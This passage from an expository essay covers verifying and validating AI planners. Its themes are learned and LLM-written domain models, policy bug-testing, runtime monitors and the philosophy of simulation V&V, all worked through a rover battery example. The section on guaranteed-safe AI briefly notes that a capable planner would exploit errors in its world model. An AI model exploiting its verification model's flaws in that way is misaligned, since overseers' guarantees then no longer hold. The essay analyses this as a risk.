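Even with a perfect meter, this monitor would interrupt every trip over sand, including those from the 86 starting charges that would have ended well. A more tolerant monitor would check only whether the model predicts that the rover still has enough charge to finish. It would not interrupt the 86 harmless trips, and it would warn rovers that start with 55 to 65 units early enough for them to get back. For rovers that start with 66 to 69 units, the shortfall would appear too late for them to get back.

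A better monitor would use the first leg to correct the forecast. If that leg took 4.5 units, the other nine should take 40.5, and the rover will still need 65.5 in all to finish. Only rovers that started with fewer than 70 units will have less than that left, so the monitor would stop exactly the 15 trips that would fail. But this assumes that the rest of the sand is like the first leg.

Monitors can check only what the system measures. If a car's perception software misses a row of cones, a monitor that compares the car's path with the detected cones will report no error. To detect the missed cones, the monitor would need a separate source of information, such as a list of planned closures, and even that would not include a lane that police had closed a minute earlier.

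Computing time can also delay a warning. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* describes an earlier system that used Spin to find safe overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car. The check itself took about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and passing messages brought the delay to about 3 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time.

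Finally, an alarm is useful only if the system has a safe way to respond. A car that detects it is in a closed freeway lane may endanger people whether it stops or keeps going. Waymo's cars had detected the flooded lanes in time to slow down, but some still drove on.

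## Planners that learn their model or have none written down

Most of the checks described so far depend on a domain model that a person wrote, and many newer planners don't have one. Some learn their model from records of past plans or use one that a language model wrote. Others follow a policy, often a trained neural network, that picks each action directly from the current state. Language models can also write a plan as ordinary text without using a formal model.

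### Keeping only what the data support

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider an agent that has no domain model and can't afford a failed plan. Their example is a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a human body. The agent can't experiment. All it has are records of plans that worked, listing every action and the full state before and after it. For each action, the learner takes

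- as preconditions, everything that was true every time the action was used
- as effects, everything that the action changed at least once.

The resulting model is safe in the sense that whenever it allows an action, the real action is possible too and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. A real precondition must have been true every time the action worked, so the learned list of preconditions may include extra ones but can't omit a real one. The learner misses an effect only if the fact in question was already true every time. In that case the fact is also on the list of preconditions, so the missing effect makes no difference.

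The drawback is that the model rules out some actions that would work. In one of Stern and Juba's examples, a truck drives from A to B while a package is waiting at B. A model learned from this record alone allows the trip only when the package is at B. A second record of the trip, with the package somewhere else, removes the false condition.

This caution helps when all the evidence comes from similar conditions. If every recorded drive over sand took place on a warm day, and the records include temperature, the learner makes warmth a precondition and the rover won't cross the sand in the cold. If the records leave temperature out, the guarantee fails, because it assumes that the recorded variables determine what each action does.

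Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, point out that a model can fit the records and still be unsafe, because it may lack a real precondition. They also prove that no safe model consistent with the same records allows more plans than the cautious one. Solving more problems without risking failure therefore requires more records.

Stern and Juba calculate how many records are enough. Let A be the number of actions, n the number of variables and d the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability 1 − δ, the planner solves all but a fraction ε of solvable problems if it has at least

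m = (2 ln d) × (A/ε) × (n + log₂(2A/δ))

records. For five actions, four true-or-false variables, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this gives 808. The bound is pessimistic. Juba and colleagues' version learns one general description of an action, such as driving any truck between any two places, and it recovered the correct model in all 12 competition domains they tried from at most two records. Those domains satisfied its assumptions, which include actions with a single possible outcome and complete observation of the state. Juba and colleagues consider these reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors.

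The bound also assumes that new problems resemble the recorded ones. Stern and Juba call a learned model adequate if its extra preconditions would rarely block the plans people use, so adequacy in their sense, as in Parker's, depends on what the model is used for.

An answer of "no plan" from such a planner is weak evidence that no plan exists. Suppose that 90% of problems are solvable and the planner misses a tenth of those. It then returns "no plan" for the 10% of problems that are unsolvable and for another 9% that are solvable, so nearly half of these answers are wrong. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) adds an optimistic model, which allows everything the records don't rule out. If there is no plan under that model, none exists. Problems that only the optimistic model can solve remain undecided.

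### Learning the cost of sand

Modelling the rover's battery requires an extension, because a list of facts can't express "subtract 45 units". *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents one called N-SAM. With n numeric variables, N-SAM needs at least n + 1 suitably different observations of an action before it can use that action. A second version, N-SAM\*, can use an action after one observation, but only in states where the observation proves it safe.

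Suppose charge is the only number, the rover has never tried the rock route, and the other actions are already correct in the model. Two drives over sand, from 60 units to 15 and from 90 to 45, show that the route uses 45. If the real precondition is a simple threshold, they also show that the drive is possible from any charge between 60 and 90. The data don't support a drive from 100, so recharging takes the rover out of the permitted range. These are the results for sending the image from each of the 101 starting charges:

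| Source of the model | Image sent | No plan found | Plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by hand, with sand at 30 | 86 | 0 | 15 |
| N-SAM, drives from 60 and 90 | 21 | 80 | 0 |
| N-SAM, drives from 60 and 100 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| N-SAM\*, one drive from 100 | 101 | 0 | 0 |

The learned models never fail, but the first one is nearly useless. One well-chosen drive helps the rover more than two badly chosen ones, because the rover can always recharge to 100 and repeat that drive.

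The guarantee assumes that the learning involves no numerical error. A battery meter that is wrong by a unit or two, or sand that varies, would violate that assumption.

Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, instead let the agent experiment. Their program keeps several candidate models and chooses actions for which they predict different results. It tolerates noisy observations, and they tested it on six benchmark domains and two tasks with a real robot arm. A rover that learned this way would soon drive over the sand to find out what happens, which is a good way to learn as long as the rover can survive a failed trip.

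### Domain models written by language models

A language model can write a domain model from a description in English, but somebody then has to judge the result. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, score it by checking whether plans transfer to and from a reference model that a person wrote. For each test problem, a planner produces a set of plans P with the reference model and a set P′ with the generated one. The score is

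½ × (share of P valid in the generated model + share of P′ valid in the reference model)

A low first share suggests that the generated model is too restrictive, and a low second share that it is too permissive.

The researchers tested three language models on eight domains, some of which were new and so could not have appeared in the training data. They ran each method 20 times per domain, for a total of 160 generated models per method. Some methods returned the generated model for correction, with a message about a reference plan that it wrongly rejected or about an action that its plans should have included.

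| Language model | Average score without feedback | Best average with feedback | Perfect models without feedback | Most perfect models with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 44% | 51% | 13 of 160 | 22 of 160 |
| gpt-5-nano | 46% | 66% | 30 of 160 | 46 of 160 |
| gpt-5-mini | 54% | 72% | 17 of 160 | 35 of 160 |

Feedback helped, and with one method gpt-5-mini produced at least one perfect model in every domain. But most of the generated models still disagreed with the reference model on some plan. The feedback was based on the reference model's plans and the actions they require. A developer who needs a new domain model has no reference, although a few plans known to work could serve the same purpose.

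Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, report much higher figures from a less demanding test. They count a problem as solved if a planner finds a plan in the generated model, without checking whether the plan is valid in the reference model. On ten domains with ten test problems each, their system solved 95% of problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 93% with GPT-5-mini. Asking the same language models for a domain model in a single attempt gave 53% and 71%.

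A model can score well on this test by leaving out constraints. If a rover model omitted the charge that driving uses, a planner would find a plan every time. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the reference model's preconditions and effects the generated models contained. In the Movie domain, the generated models lacked 15% of the effects, yet the planner "solved" every problem. In Barman, a harder domain about mixing drinks, GPT-5-mini's models contained 93% of the preconditions and 92% of the effects, but the planner solved only a third of the problems. This second measure doesn't penalise false conditions that the language model added.

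A perfect score on Oswald and colleagues' test shows only that a model agrees with the reference. Suppose the reference is the rover's original model, with sand at 30 units, and a language model writes one with the correct figure of 45. From 60 units, the reference allows four sensible plans: either route, with or without recharging first. The generated model rejects one of them, crossing the sand without recharging, and the three it allows are all valid in the reference. It scores ½ × (¾ + 1) = 87.5%, while a model that repeated the false figure would score 100%. If the test problem started at 90 units, both would score 100%, because both would allow all four plans.

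A benchmark's reference model is correct by definition because the domain does not exist in the real world, but when the domain is real, someone has to check the reference model against it too.

### When a policy's failure is a bug

A trained policy gives a tester even less to inspect. It has no preconditions to compare with a requirement and no figure for sand, only a network that turns states into actions. Testers can still run it and look for failures, but some failures are unavoidable under any policy. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a state as a bug only if another policy would do better from there. Formally, a state s is a bug when V^π(s), the result of following policy π from s, differs from V\*(s), the best result any policy could achieve from s. The result might be the cost of the plan or whether the policy reaches the goal.

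Suppose a trained policy makes the same choices as the rover's usual engine. From A with 60 units, it drives over the sand and never sends the image. That state is a bug, because the rock route would have worked. The policy also fails from B with 15 units and no image yet, but that state is not a bug, because any other policy would fail there too.

Steinmetz and colleagues show that a policy can fail even if each of its decisions, taken separately, belongs to some successful policy, so looking for individual bad decisions can miss the failure. Suppose there are two places, each with a path to the goal and a path to the other place. An agent that goes to the other place first can still succeed if it then heads for the goal, but a policy that always goes to the other place will move back and forth forever.

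Confirming a bug is at least as hard as planning, and developers often train policies for tasks where planning is too slow. A tester therefore needs an oracle that can confirm some bugs quickly. Planning researchers have many ways to calculate a lower bound on the resources a plan needs, but Steinmetz and colleagues prove that these bounds can't confirm a bug. If the policy's plan uses 60 units and every plan needs at least 50, a better plan may or may not exist. To confirm the bug, the tester has to find a better plan, such as the 55-unit sand plan in the rover's original model.

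In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to safety when an action can have several outcomes. If another vehicle hits a car and the car could not have avoided it, there is no bug, but there is one if the car accelerates towards a wall. By this definition, every earlier state in which the car could still have avoided the wall is also a bug, even many steps before the crash. To locate the mistake, Jain and colleagues define a fault as a decision that can take the agent from a state where some policy could guarantee safety to one where none can. If failing to send the image counts as unsafe, the rover's fault is the decision to drive over sand from 60 units.

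Their method first searches for a run that ends in an unsafe state, then uses an oracle to check whether a safe alternative existed, and finally works backwards along the run to find the faults. The oracle can also check whether changing a single decision would have avoided the danger, which helps developers judge how hard the bug is to fix. In their experiments, checking safety often took little computation because an alternative only had to avoid the danger, not reach the goal optimally.

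All of this requires a model, even though the policy doesn't, because the oracle has to predict what other actions would have done. If sand uses 30 units in the oracle's model, the oracle would predict that the rover reaches B with 30 left and would not flag the decision.

### Easier problems as oracles

Metamorphic testing needs less information about what actions do. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, proposed comparing a policy's results on two states, one known to be easier. If the policy does worse on the easier state, that state is a bug, because a better policy could do at least as well there as on the harder one. They tried this on three simple video games by making obstacles easier to avoid. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) derives such pairs automatically from a planning model by finding states from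 which an agent can match everything it could do from another state.

More charge is never a disadvantage for the rover, so starting with 60 units should be no harder than starting with 54. On real sand, the policy succeeds from 54, because it recharges first, but fails from 60. A tester who sees these two trips knows that the policy has a bug, without knowing how much charge it takes to cross sand or what the rover should have done. The test still relies on the claim that extra charge does no harm in the real world, but this is much easier to defend than a figure for the charge used on sand. The trips also have to be real, because both would succeed in a simulator where crossing sand uses 30 units.

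Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, used similar comparisons on four trained agents that search for objects in simulated homes. They altered each task in one of four ways and counted a violation if the agent then finished in fewer steps:

| Change to the task | Why it shouldn't shorten the search |
|---|---|
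| send the agent towards another object first | a detour adds distance |
| replace one action with an unrelated one | the extra action wastes a step |
| narrow the camera's field of view | the agent sees less at a time |
| change materials or lighting | the route stays the same |

On average, 31.9% of the tests produced a violation. In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet but only 113 when it had an additional goal on the way. Even a one-step saving counted as a violation, so small variations between runs could explain some violations, but many of the savings were large. With one agent, detours shortened 67.2% of the short tasks, and 45.9% by more than a fifth.

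A shorter second run proves that a shorter route existed, but not that the agent made a bad decision, because these agents don't know the layout of the home or where the object is. An agent can sensibly search the likeliest room first and still find the object in the last. Wu and colleagues attribute one of the improvements to what the agent saw on its detour, and suggest that a narrower view helped an agent recognise a chair because the chair filled more of the image. The violations caused by new lighting are better evidence of a weakness, although the fault may lie in perception rather than planning. In one example, dimmer light made a bed stand out from its background and cut the search from 149 steps to 44.

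### Checking plans written as text

When a language model plans in ordinary text, a validator such as VAL can't read the plan. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can translate such plans into a form that a model checker can read. The language model receives a description of the problem and a plan. It writes a state machine in which each step of the plan changes the state, along with a formula that holds if the goal eventually becomes true. The model checker NuSMV then determines whether the formula holds.

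The researchers tested this on a simplified set of problems from PlanBench, where the only task was to decide whether a plan was valid. They also asked the same language models to judge the plans directly, without a model checker:

| Language model | Method | Correct, of plans with a verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | translate and check | 52.06% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o | judge directly | 80.37% | 0% |
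| GPT-5 | translate and check | 95.89% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 | judge directly | 99.59% | 0% |

The cases without a verdict are mostly translations that NuSMV couldn't read. If they count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with the model checker falls to about 89%, which is lower than its accuracy when asked directly. Using the model checker also took GPT-5 three times as long.

When GPT-5's verdict was wrong, it had usually rejected a valid plan, which is safer than accepting an invalid one. But Ramani and colleagues also found translations that passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan meant. NuSMV can reliably check a state machine, but not whether the state machine represents the plan. The same language model also writes the formula for the goal, so one misunderstanding can affect both the state machine and the formula and go unnoticed.

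Translation can also hide missing information. Suppose a plan reads "cross the sand, take the picture and send it", and the description doesn't mention the battery. The translator may produce a state machine without a battery, in which the plan succeeds. If it instead invents a figure for the charge used in crossing sand, the verdict depends on a number nobody measured.

Direct judgement scores better here, but it leaves nothing to inspect, whereas a translation lets an engineer see and correct the preconditions the language model supplied. If a PDDL domain model already exists, it makes more sense to translate only the plan and give it to a validator, because the language model then has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

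### Guarantees that rest on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to obtain guarantees about AI systems whose inner workings nobody can read. The method has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

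With the proof, people would not need to trust the AI system, but they would have to trust the world model. The obvious objection is that nobody can validate such a model well enough. Oreskes and colleagues' argument about groundwater models applies even more strongly to a model that has to include people and institutions. A capable planner would also tend to choose plans that exploit the model's errors.

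One reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the possibilities it allows include what really happens. For the rover, a range of 30 to 45 units for sand would be enough, but a wide range may leave no plan that the verifier can approve. Another is that a monitor can check the world model's assumptions during operation, as ModelPlex does. Both replies are convincing for a battery or a train's brakes, where engineers can measure the quantities that matter, but much weaker for a system that acts across a whole economy, because nobody has a list of those quantities.

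LeanPlan's 2026 proofs cover the planner but take the domain model as given. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, from November 2026, learns both its world model and its safety constraint from recorded data. The data must include violations as well as safe behaviour, and every observation must include the measured distance to the nearest violation. Stern and Juba's method needs only records of success, but it works only where actions are simple and predictable. The November planner can handle more complicated motion, but it enforces safety "in the learned model rather than in the environment".

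## Whether verification and validation can be cleanly separated

When a planner works from a written domain model, the job of checking it seems to divide neatly among people who need never meet. The case for dividing it is an argument with four premises:

1. The engine is sound for the model, meaning that every plan it returns is valid under the model.
2. The model entails the requirements, so for any valid plan the model predicts that the requirements will be met.
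3. The requirements capture the need, so a plan that really meets them is acceptable.
4. The model is adequate, so a plan that meets the requirements in the model's predictions also meets them in the world.

If all four are true and the executive works correctly, every plan the planner returns will be acceptable. Each premise compares a different pair of things, so it seems each can be checked separately. A programmer can prove the engine sound without knowing anything about the sand, and an engineer can use a battery meter to measure the sand's effect on the battery without reading the engine's code. If the modeller then changes 30 to 45, a soundness proof that covers every model also covers the new one.

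Smith and colleagues used a shorter version of this argument for the Remote Agent, without a separate premise that the model is adequate. The argument for the rover needs that premise. When the rover's model includes the 20-unit reserve, the first three premises are true, but a rover that starts with 75 to 89 units still finishes below the reserve because the model is wrong about sand.

The conclusion covers only the plans the engine returns. An engine that always ran out of time would never return an unacceptable plan, so the argument would hold for it too.

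### One engine, many models

This argument is somewhat stronger for planning than for most software. Fox and colleagues describe the engine as "largely stable across applications", with a separate model for each. Every new application therefore adds evidence about the same engine, and its developers can concentrate on the model, where most errors have been.

The Remote Agent's record fits this picture less well. Engine bugs were the largest class in Smith and colleagues' count, although Bernard and colleagues blamed the engine for few of the problems. But the Remote Agent's planner was the first to run on a spacecraft's own processor, so it had no long record of earlier applications. The counts are a reason not to trust a new engine too soon, but they aren't an objection to separation, because the team could usually tell which part was at fault. Convergence bugs are the exception, since that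 class is named for a symptom and not a part.

Fox and colleagues also list the challenge of showing that search heuristics behave reliably and predictably, which belongs to neither the engine nor the model. *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) places the Remote Agent's heuristics outside the planning engine, in a knowledge base alongside the domain model, but the heuristics were an integral part of the system that flew. An engine's good record in other applications is weak evidence about heuristics written for a new application.

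### When errors cancel

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that checks on computer simulations don't divide neatly into verification and validation. Climate simulations, for example, start from equations for continuous change that nobody can solve exactly. Programmers discretize the equations, replacing continuous time and space with small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) gives the field's usual definitions. Verification is determining whether the output comes close to the true solution of the original equations, and validation is determining whether those equations represent the real system well enough for the purpose.

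The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss concluded that simulation raises no new questions about knowledge, because half the work is ordinary modelling and the other half is mathematics. Winsberg disagrees. According to Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, he argues that mathematicians can rarely show that the output is near the true solution when equations are complex and non-linear. In his view, scientists therefore test the equations and the approximations together, against known cases and real data, and judge the results "all at once".

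If a simulation fails to match the data, scientists face the Duhem problem of not knowing whether to blame the equations or the approximations. A match is ambiguous too, because an error in one may cancel an error in the other.

Modellers sometimes make errors cancel on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites the Arakawa operator, used in atmospheric simulation, as a case in which scientists chose equations partly to offset discretization errors. Nobody can validate such equations separately, because they were meant to be right only in combination with the discretization.

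The same thing could happen to the rover. Suppose its engine saves memory by tracking charge in blocks of 20 units, rounding down the battery's charge and rounding up the amount each step needs. The sand route then counts as 40 units, the image as 20 and the transmission as 20, for a total of 80. The engine therefore recharges the rover first unless it starts with at least 80 units. The trip really takes 70 units, so the rover succeeds from all 101 starting charges, even though the model still gives 30 for sand. Replacing the blocks with exact arithmetic would correct the engine but cause 15 failures.

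Someone who saw only the finished trips would find no error in either part, but separate checks would expose both errors. Running the engine from 60 units would reveal a recharge that the model doesn't require, and a drive over the sand would reveal the missing 15 units. In Winsberg's cases, scientists can't check the program separately because they don't have the true solution to compare with its output.

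Johannes Lenhard argues that a simulation can't run until its adjustable parameters, the numbers modellers tune to fit data, have values, so modellers have to consult the data before they can verify anything. Jebeile and Ardourel reply that this affects only the order of work. Once the values are fixed, they argue, scientists can verify the program and validate the model separately, using different evidence for each.

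### Replies to Winsberg

Margaret Morrison, another philosopher of science, thinks Winsberg overstates the entanglement. As Jebeile and Ardourel report her view, past mistakes with numerical methods don't show that the methods are unsound, and verification has well-developed techniques for particular kinds of error. One is the method of manufactured solutions, in which a tester chooses the answer first and then constructs a problem to fit it. Suppose a program solves equations of the form u′ + u = f(t), where u′ is the rate of change of u. The tester picks u = t². Since u′ is then 2t, the matching problem is

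u′ + u = t² + 2t, with u = 0 at the start

The program should return t², and any difference is an error in the program, whatever the equation was supposed to represent. A tester can check a planner similarly by writing a plan first and then building a problem that the plan solves. If the engine finds no plan, the tester knows that one existed.

Jebeile and Ardourel add the Lax theorem, which concerns linear equations solved in small steps by a standard method. As the steps shrink, the computed solution approaches the true one if and only if the error of a single step shrinks to zero and the computed values stay within a fixed bound. Scientists can establish both conditions without empirical data. However, the theorem covers linear methods, and Winsberg's claim was about non-linear models. Morrison concedes that discretization errors are particularly hard to estimate and that the mathematical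 and empirical sides aren't completely independent.

Jebeile and Ardourel put more weight on formal methods, which use logic to prove properties of software. Their main example is ADCIRC, a program that predicts flooding from hurricanes. It divides the sea and the shore into a mesh with more than 1.2 million elements. John Baugh and Alper Altuntas used a tool called Alloy to check properties of such meshes, for instance that no mesh has parts connected only at a single point. Alloy took less than a minute on a laptop to prove that this held for every mesh within the size limit they set.

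This counts as verification of a complex non-linear simulation, but it answers only part of Winsberg's worry. A well-formed mesh doesn't guarantee that the computed water levels are close to the true solution of the equations, and Winsberg said that mathematical arguments for that step were missing.

Jebeile and Ardourel think that verification and validation are separable in some fields and entangled in others, and that formal methods are making them separable in more cases. In a 2017 survey they cite, 21.2% of respondents verified models formally and 35.8% used systematic trial and error. Of the formally verified models, 11% went to an outside body for accreditation, compared with 1% of those checked by trial and error. Winsberg similarly conceded in 2018 that the division more or less works in some areas of engineering, such as simulations used to assure the safety of nuclear weapons.

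### Leaving the tested parts alone

Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, attributes much of the entanglement between verification and validation to how people work. In the cycle that Winsberg describes for climate science, researchers compare a simulation with data and, if the two disagree, change either the equations or the approximations and try again. Pronskikh would split the work by level. Modellers first build and verify models of elementary processes, such as a particle hitting a nucleus, and validate them on their own data. Simulationists then embed these models in a model of something larger, such as a particle accelerator, and compare the larger model with different data. If it fails, they may change only the larger model.

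This rule exists because adjustments made for one case often spoil others. Someone could alter the density of a nucleus until a simulation gave the right temperature for one part of an accelerator, but the program would then be less reliable for other particles and targets. Pronskikh accepts that the rule isn't always practical and that free adjustment may fit the available data better.

Suppose a modeller knows only that the rover's trips over sand use 15 units more than predicted. The modeller might add the 15 units to the amount the model assigns to transmission, which would hide the error until the rover made a trip without transmitting. If somebody had already measured separately how much transmission uses, Pronskikh's rule would forbid that change, and the modeller would have to look elsewhere for the error.

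Pronskikh also recommends simulating the same thing with two or more different models. Agreement between them is evidence only about the parts they don't share. The accelerator programs MAD and Synergia, for example, make very different assumptions about particle beams but rely on the same theory of electromagnetism. Similarly, if two planning engines use the same domain model, their agreement that crossing the sand takes 30 units isn't evidence that the figure is correct.

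### What carries over to planners

Except where quantities change continuously, a validator can check a plan exactly, so nobody has to estimate how close the planner came to a correct solution. Winsberg's point about missing mathematics therefore mostly doesn't apply to planning.

His point about compromise does apply to planning. He observes that scientists choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and modellers write planning domains with the same concern. Jónsson and colleagues write that the constraints between activities in the Remote Agent's model could in principle have taken any form, but they allowed only equalities between parameters and simple limits on the time between events, which kept planning efficient. Becker and Smith report that expert users of Planware sometimes modify their models slightly so that Planware generates faster or better schedulers.

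Such edits can later make the model wrong about the world. Suppose the rover's engine is running out of time, and the modeller deletes the rock route, which the engine never uses. Deleting an action can only remove plans, so every plan the engine returns is still valid under the original model. Later somebody corrects the sand figure to 45 and asks for a trip that leaves 40 units in the battery. The engine reports that no such plan exists, although the rock route would leave 40. An analyst who compares the file with the terrain will notice the missing route, but can't tell from the file whether the deletion was a mistake or was made deliberately to save planning time.

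One solution is to keep two files, a full model meant to describe the world and an edited one for the engine. A validator then checks every plan against the full model. The edited model can even leave out the battery to simplify the search, because the validator will reject any plan that needs more charge than the rover has. However, the engine may spend time on plans that the validator rejects, or miss the only plan that would have worked.

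A deeper difficulty concerns adequacy. Let R be the set of plans that an engine returns, V the set that the model allows, and A the set that would be acceptable in the world. The argument for separation then has a simple form:

R ⊆ V and V ⊆ A, so R ⊆ A

If the engine is sound, then R ⊆ V, meaning that everything in R is also in V. The premises about the model and the requirements together imply that V ⊆ A. This second relation doesn't involve the engine, so developers can check it before choosing one.

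But V ⊆ A is a very demanding condition. It fails for the rover at 60 units, because the model allows the direct trip over sand. If the engine always chooses the rock route, the rover still succeeds, so the model is good enough for that engine. Parker's kind of adequacy depends on how people use the model, so it comes closer to R ⊆ A. That standard is more realistic, but it is also what the whole argument is meant to establish, and nobody can check it without knowing both the engine and the terrain. Testing the model on a random sample of allowed plans is not an adequate substitute, because engines tend to select plans that look better in the model than they are.

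Developers can therefore make the model so cautious that every plan it allows will work, as when the modeller adds 15 units to both routes. The checks can then be done separately, but the planner will miss some good plans. Alternatively, they can keep a less cautious model and test it together with a particular engine.

Jónsson and colleagues argue that a plan's validity in the real world is "inherently tied to the mechanism that executes it", which is called the executive. The Remote Agent's plans left some choices, such as exact start times, for the executive to make during the flight. An executive that can reason quickly may succeed with a plan that leaves a lot open. One that can't reason at all needs every detail in advance, which makes the plan brittle because it fits only one course of events. The same plan can therefore work with one executive and fail with another, even if the model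 and the terrain stay the same.

When a planner is a trained policy, no model defines which plans are allowed, so testers have no intermediate step at which to check its plans. They can still compare the policy's behaviour with the written requirements, and the requirements with the need they are meant to meet.

### Two tests with the same logic

Verification and validation may call for the same kind of reasoning even when they are separate steps. Cengarle and Haeberer, in *A formal approach to specification-based black-box testing*, treat both as testing a theory, the specification, against evidence. In verification the evidence comes from running a program, and in validation it comes from people's examples of how the product they have in mind behaves. A failed test means revising the program in verification and the specification in validation. In either case, a passed test confirms the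 theory only if infinitely many more tests also pass or if one assumes a uniformity hypothesis.

A domain model adds a case that Cengarle and Haeberer don't discuss. The sand is real, like a program, but nobody can revise it to match the theory, so the model has to change. The logic of the test is the same, but what people are willing to change afterwards is different.

Cengarle and Haeberer also explain why it is hard to tell from some tests which part is wrong. The usual method is to derive a prediction from a theory and check whether it comes true, but a correct prediction supports irrelevant claims along with relevant ones. If the rover starts with 90 units and sends its image as predicted, the success seems to support everything in the model, including the figure of 30 for sand.

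They recommend the bootstrap strategy, which the philosopher Clark Glymour developed from ideas of Rudolf Carnap. The tester uses the theory and the evidence to calculate a value for each quantity in the hypothesis, then checks whether those values satisfy the hypothesis. To test the claim that sand uses 30 units, the tester needs a value for sand alone. The charge at the end of the trip isn't enough, because 90 − 20 = 70 gives only the total for driving, taking the image and transmitting it. A reading on arrival at B gives 90 − 45 = 45, which refutes the claim.

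This reduces the Duhem problem but does not remove it. The calculation still assumes that the meter works and that the rover took the planned path, so the tester needs other evidence for both assumptions.

### What a proof can cover

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform. Algorithms are logical structures, so people can prove things about them, but programs, in his view, are causal models of those structures. If he is right, proof can't put even a planner's engine beyond doubt. The article caused a furious dispute among computer scientists.

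In *Fetzer*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) briefly refutes the claim that program verification is impossible. Verification compares a program with a specification. If nothing could violate the specification, a single step of logic proves that the program meets it. This shows that verification is possible, but such a specification is useless. For a specification that rules something out, the proof has to assume that the computer will execute the program as the programming language defines it.

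So even the premise that the engine is sound contains a claim about the world. For most planners, this claim matters much less than those in the domain model. People have good evidence that the processors and compilers work, because many other programs rely on them, but no comparable evidence about a patch of sand that no rover has crossed.

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that the main problem is in the model. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers hadn't allowed for. A proof that the program met its specification would probably not have helped, because whoever wrote the specification could have forgotten the moon too. Smith therefore thinks computer scientists should stop calling such proofs "correctness"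 proofs and speak of "relative consistency" between two descriptions.

He also doubts that the specification is always the standard for judging the program. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, a program returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, but the specification's author wanted 2 and 7, so both the specification and the program have to change. If the new specification excludes only 1, the program may return −1 and −14. People keep adjusting both until they agree with each other and, with luck, with what somebody wanted. Cengarle and Haeberer's rule about which one to revise is therefore too simple, although a failed test still shows that the two disagree.

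The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a similar point in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. She writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." Her claim is compatible with Fox and colleagues' view that most planning errors are in domain models, because they were describing errors of every kind, most of which never cause an accident.

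A simulator whose figures come from test drives can test a planner's model against the world. Smith therefore goes too far in holding that simulations test only the relation between a program and its model, though this is true of a simulator built from the planner's own model.

### Four places to draw the line

These arguments suggest four places to draw the line between verification and validation. Here is how each would classify the rover's false figure for sand, and a search that takes an hour when the mission allows a minute:

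| Where the line runs | The figure for sand | The time-out |
|---|---|---|
| at the model file | validation | verification |
| at the written requirements | verification, if sending the image is a requirement | verification, if the one-minute limit is a requirement |
| between text and world | validation | validation, because speed depends on a real computer |
| nowhere | the model disagrees with the sand | the engine, model and computer together miss the limit |

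Drawing the line at the model file matches how planning teams divide their work. Engine developers are responsible for everything up to the file, and modellers are responsible for the file itself. This works well for the sand, where the engine's developers have nothing to correct, but in the case of the time-out it makes them responsible for a delay that the modeller may have caused, for instance by listing the actions in an unhelpful order.

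Requirements traditionally mark the line between verification and validation, which suits a customer who wants to know whether a supplier has delivered what the contract promised. If the contract says that the rover must send its image, the failure from 60 units is a verification failure. That label is accurate, but it hides the fact that no amount of comparing documents would have found the error. For the time-out, the line usefully separates the question of whether the planner meets the limit from whether one minute is the right limit.

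Drawing the line between text and world matches Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction and is the most useful guide to what evidence a tester needs. A tester can compare two texts at a desk, but must drive the rover on sand to check the model's figure for sand, and must run the planner on the computer the rover will carry to check a time limit. Jónsson and colleagues proved that the Remote Agent's planning procedure was complete, meaning that it will find a plan if one exists, but such a proof doesn't establish how many seconds the search could take. Applied strictly, this line also makes every test run validation, since a running program is part of the world. Most engineers would find that odd when the test only checks whether a plan obeys the model.

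Winsberg's work suggests drawing no general line and judging the whole system by its results. That goes too far in the sand example, where one number is wrong, a meter can show the error, and correcting it doesn't change the engine. Even someone who avoids the words "verification" and "validation" should record which two things disagreed.

The time-out supports Winsberg's view better than the sand does. A faster computer, a longer time limit, a better heuristic, a reordered model or a model without the rock route might solve the problem. Each repair changes a different part, and none of those parts need have contained an error. In the sand case the tester doesn't yet know which part is wrong, but the time-out may not come from any single wrong part.

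The Remote Agent's time limit was even harder to separate from the rest. Its executive requested each plan in advance and set the start time to the current time plus the time allowed for planning, typically between one and four hours. An engineer who lengthened the limit to help the search therefore also changed the planning problem, because the plan now started later and some start times were harder for the planner than others.
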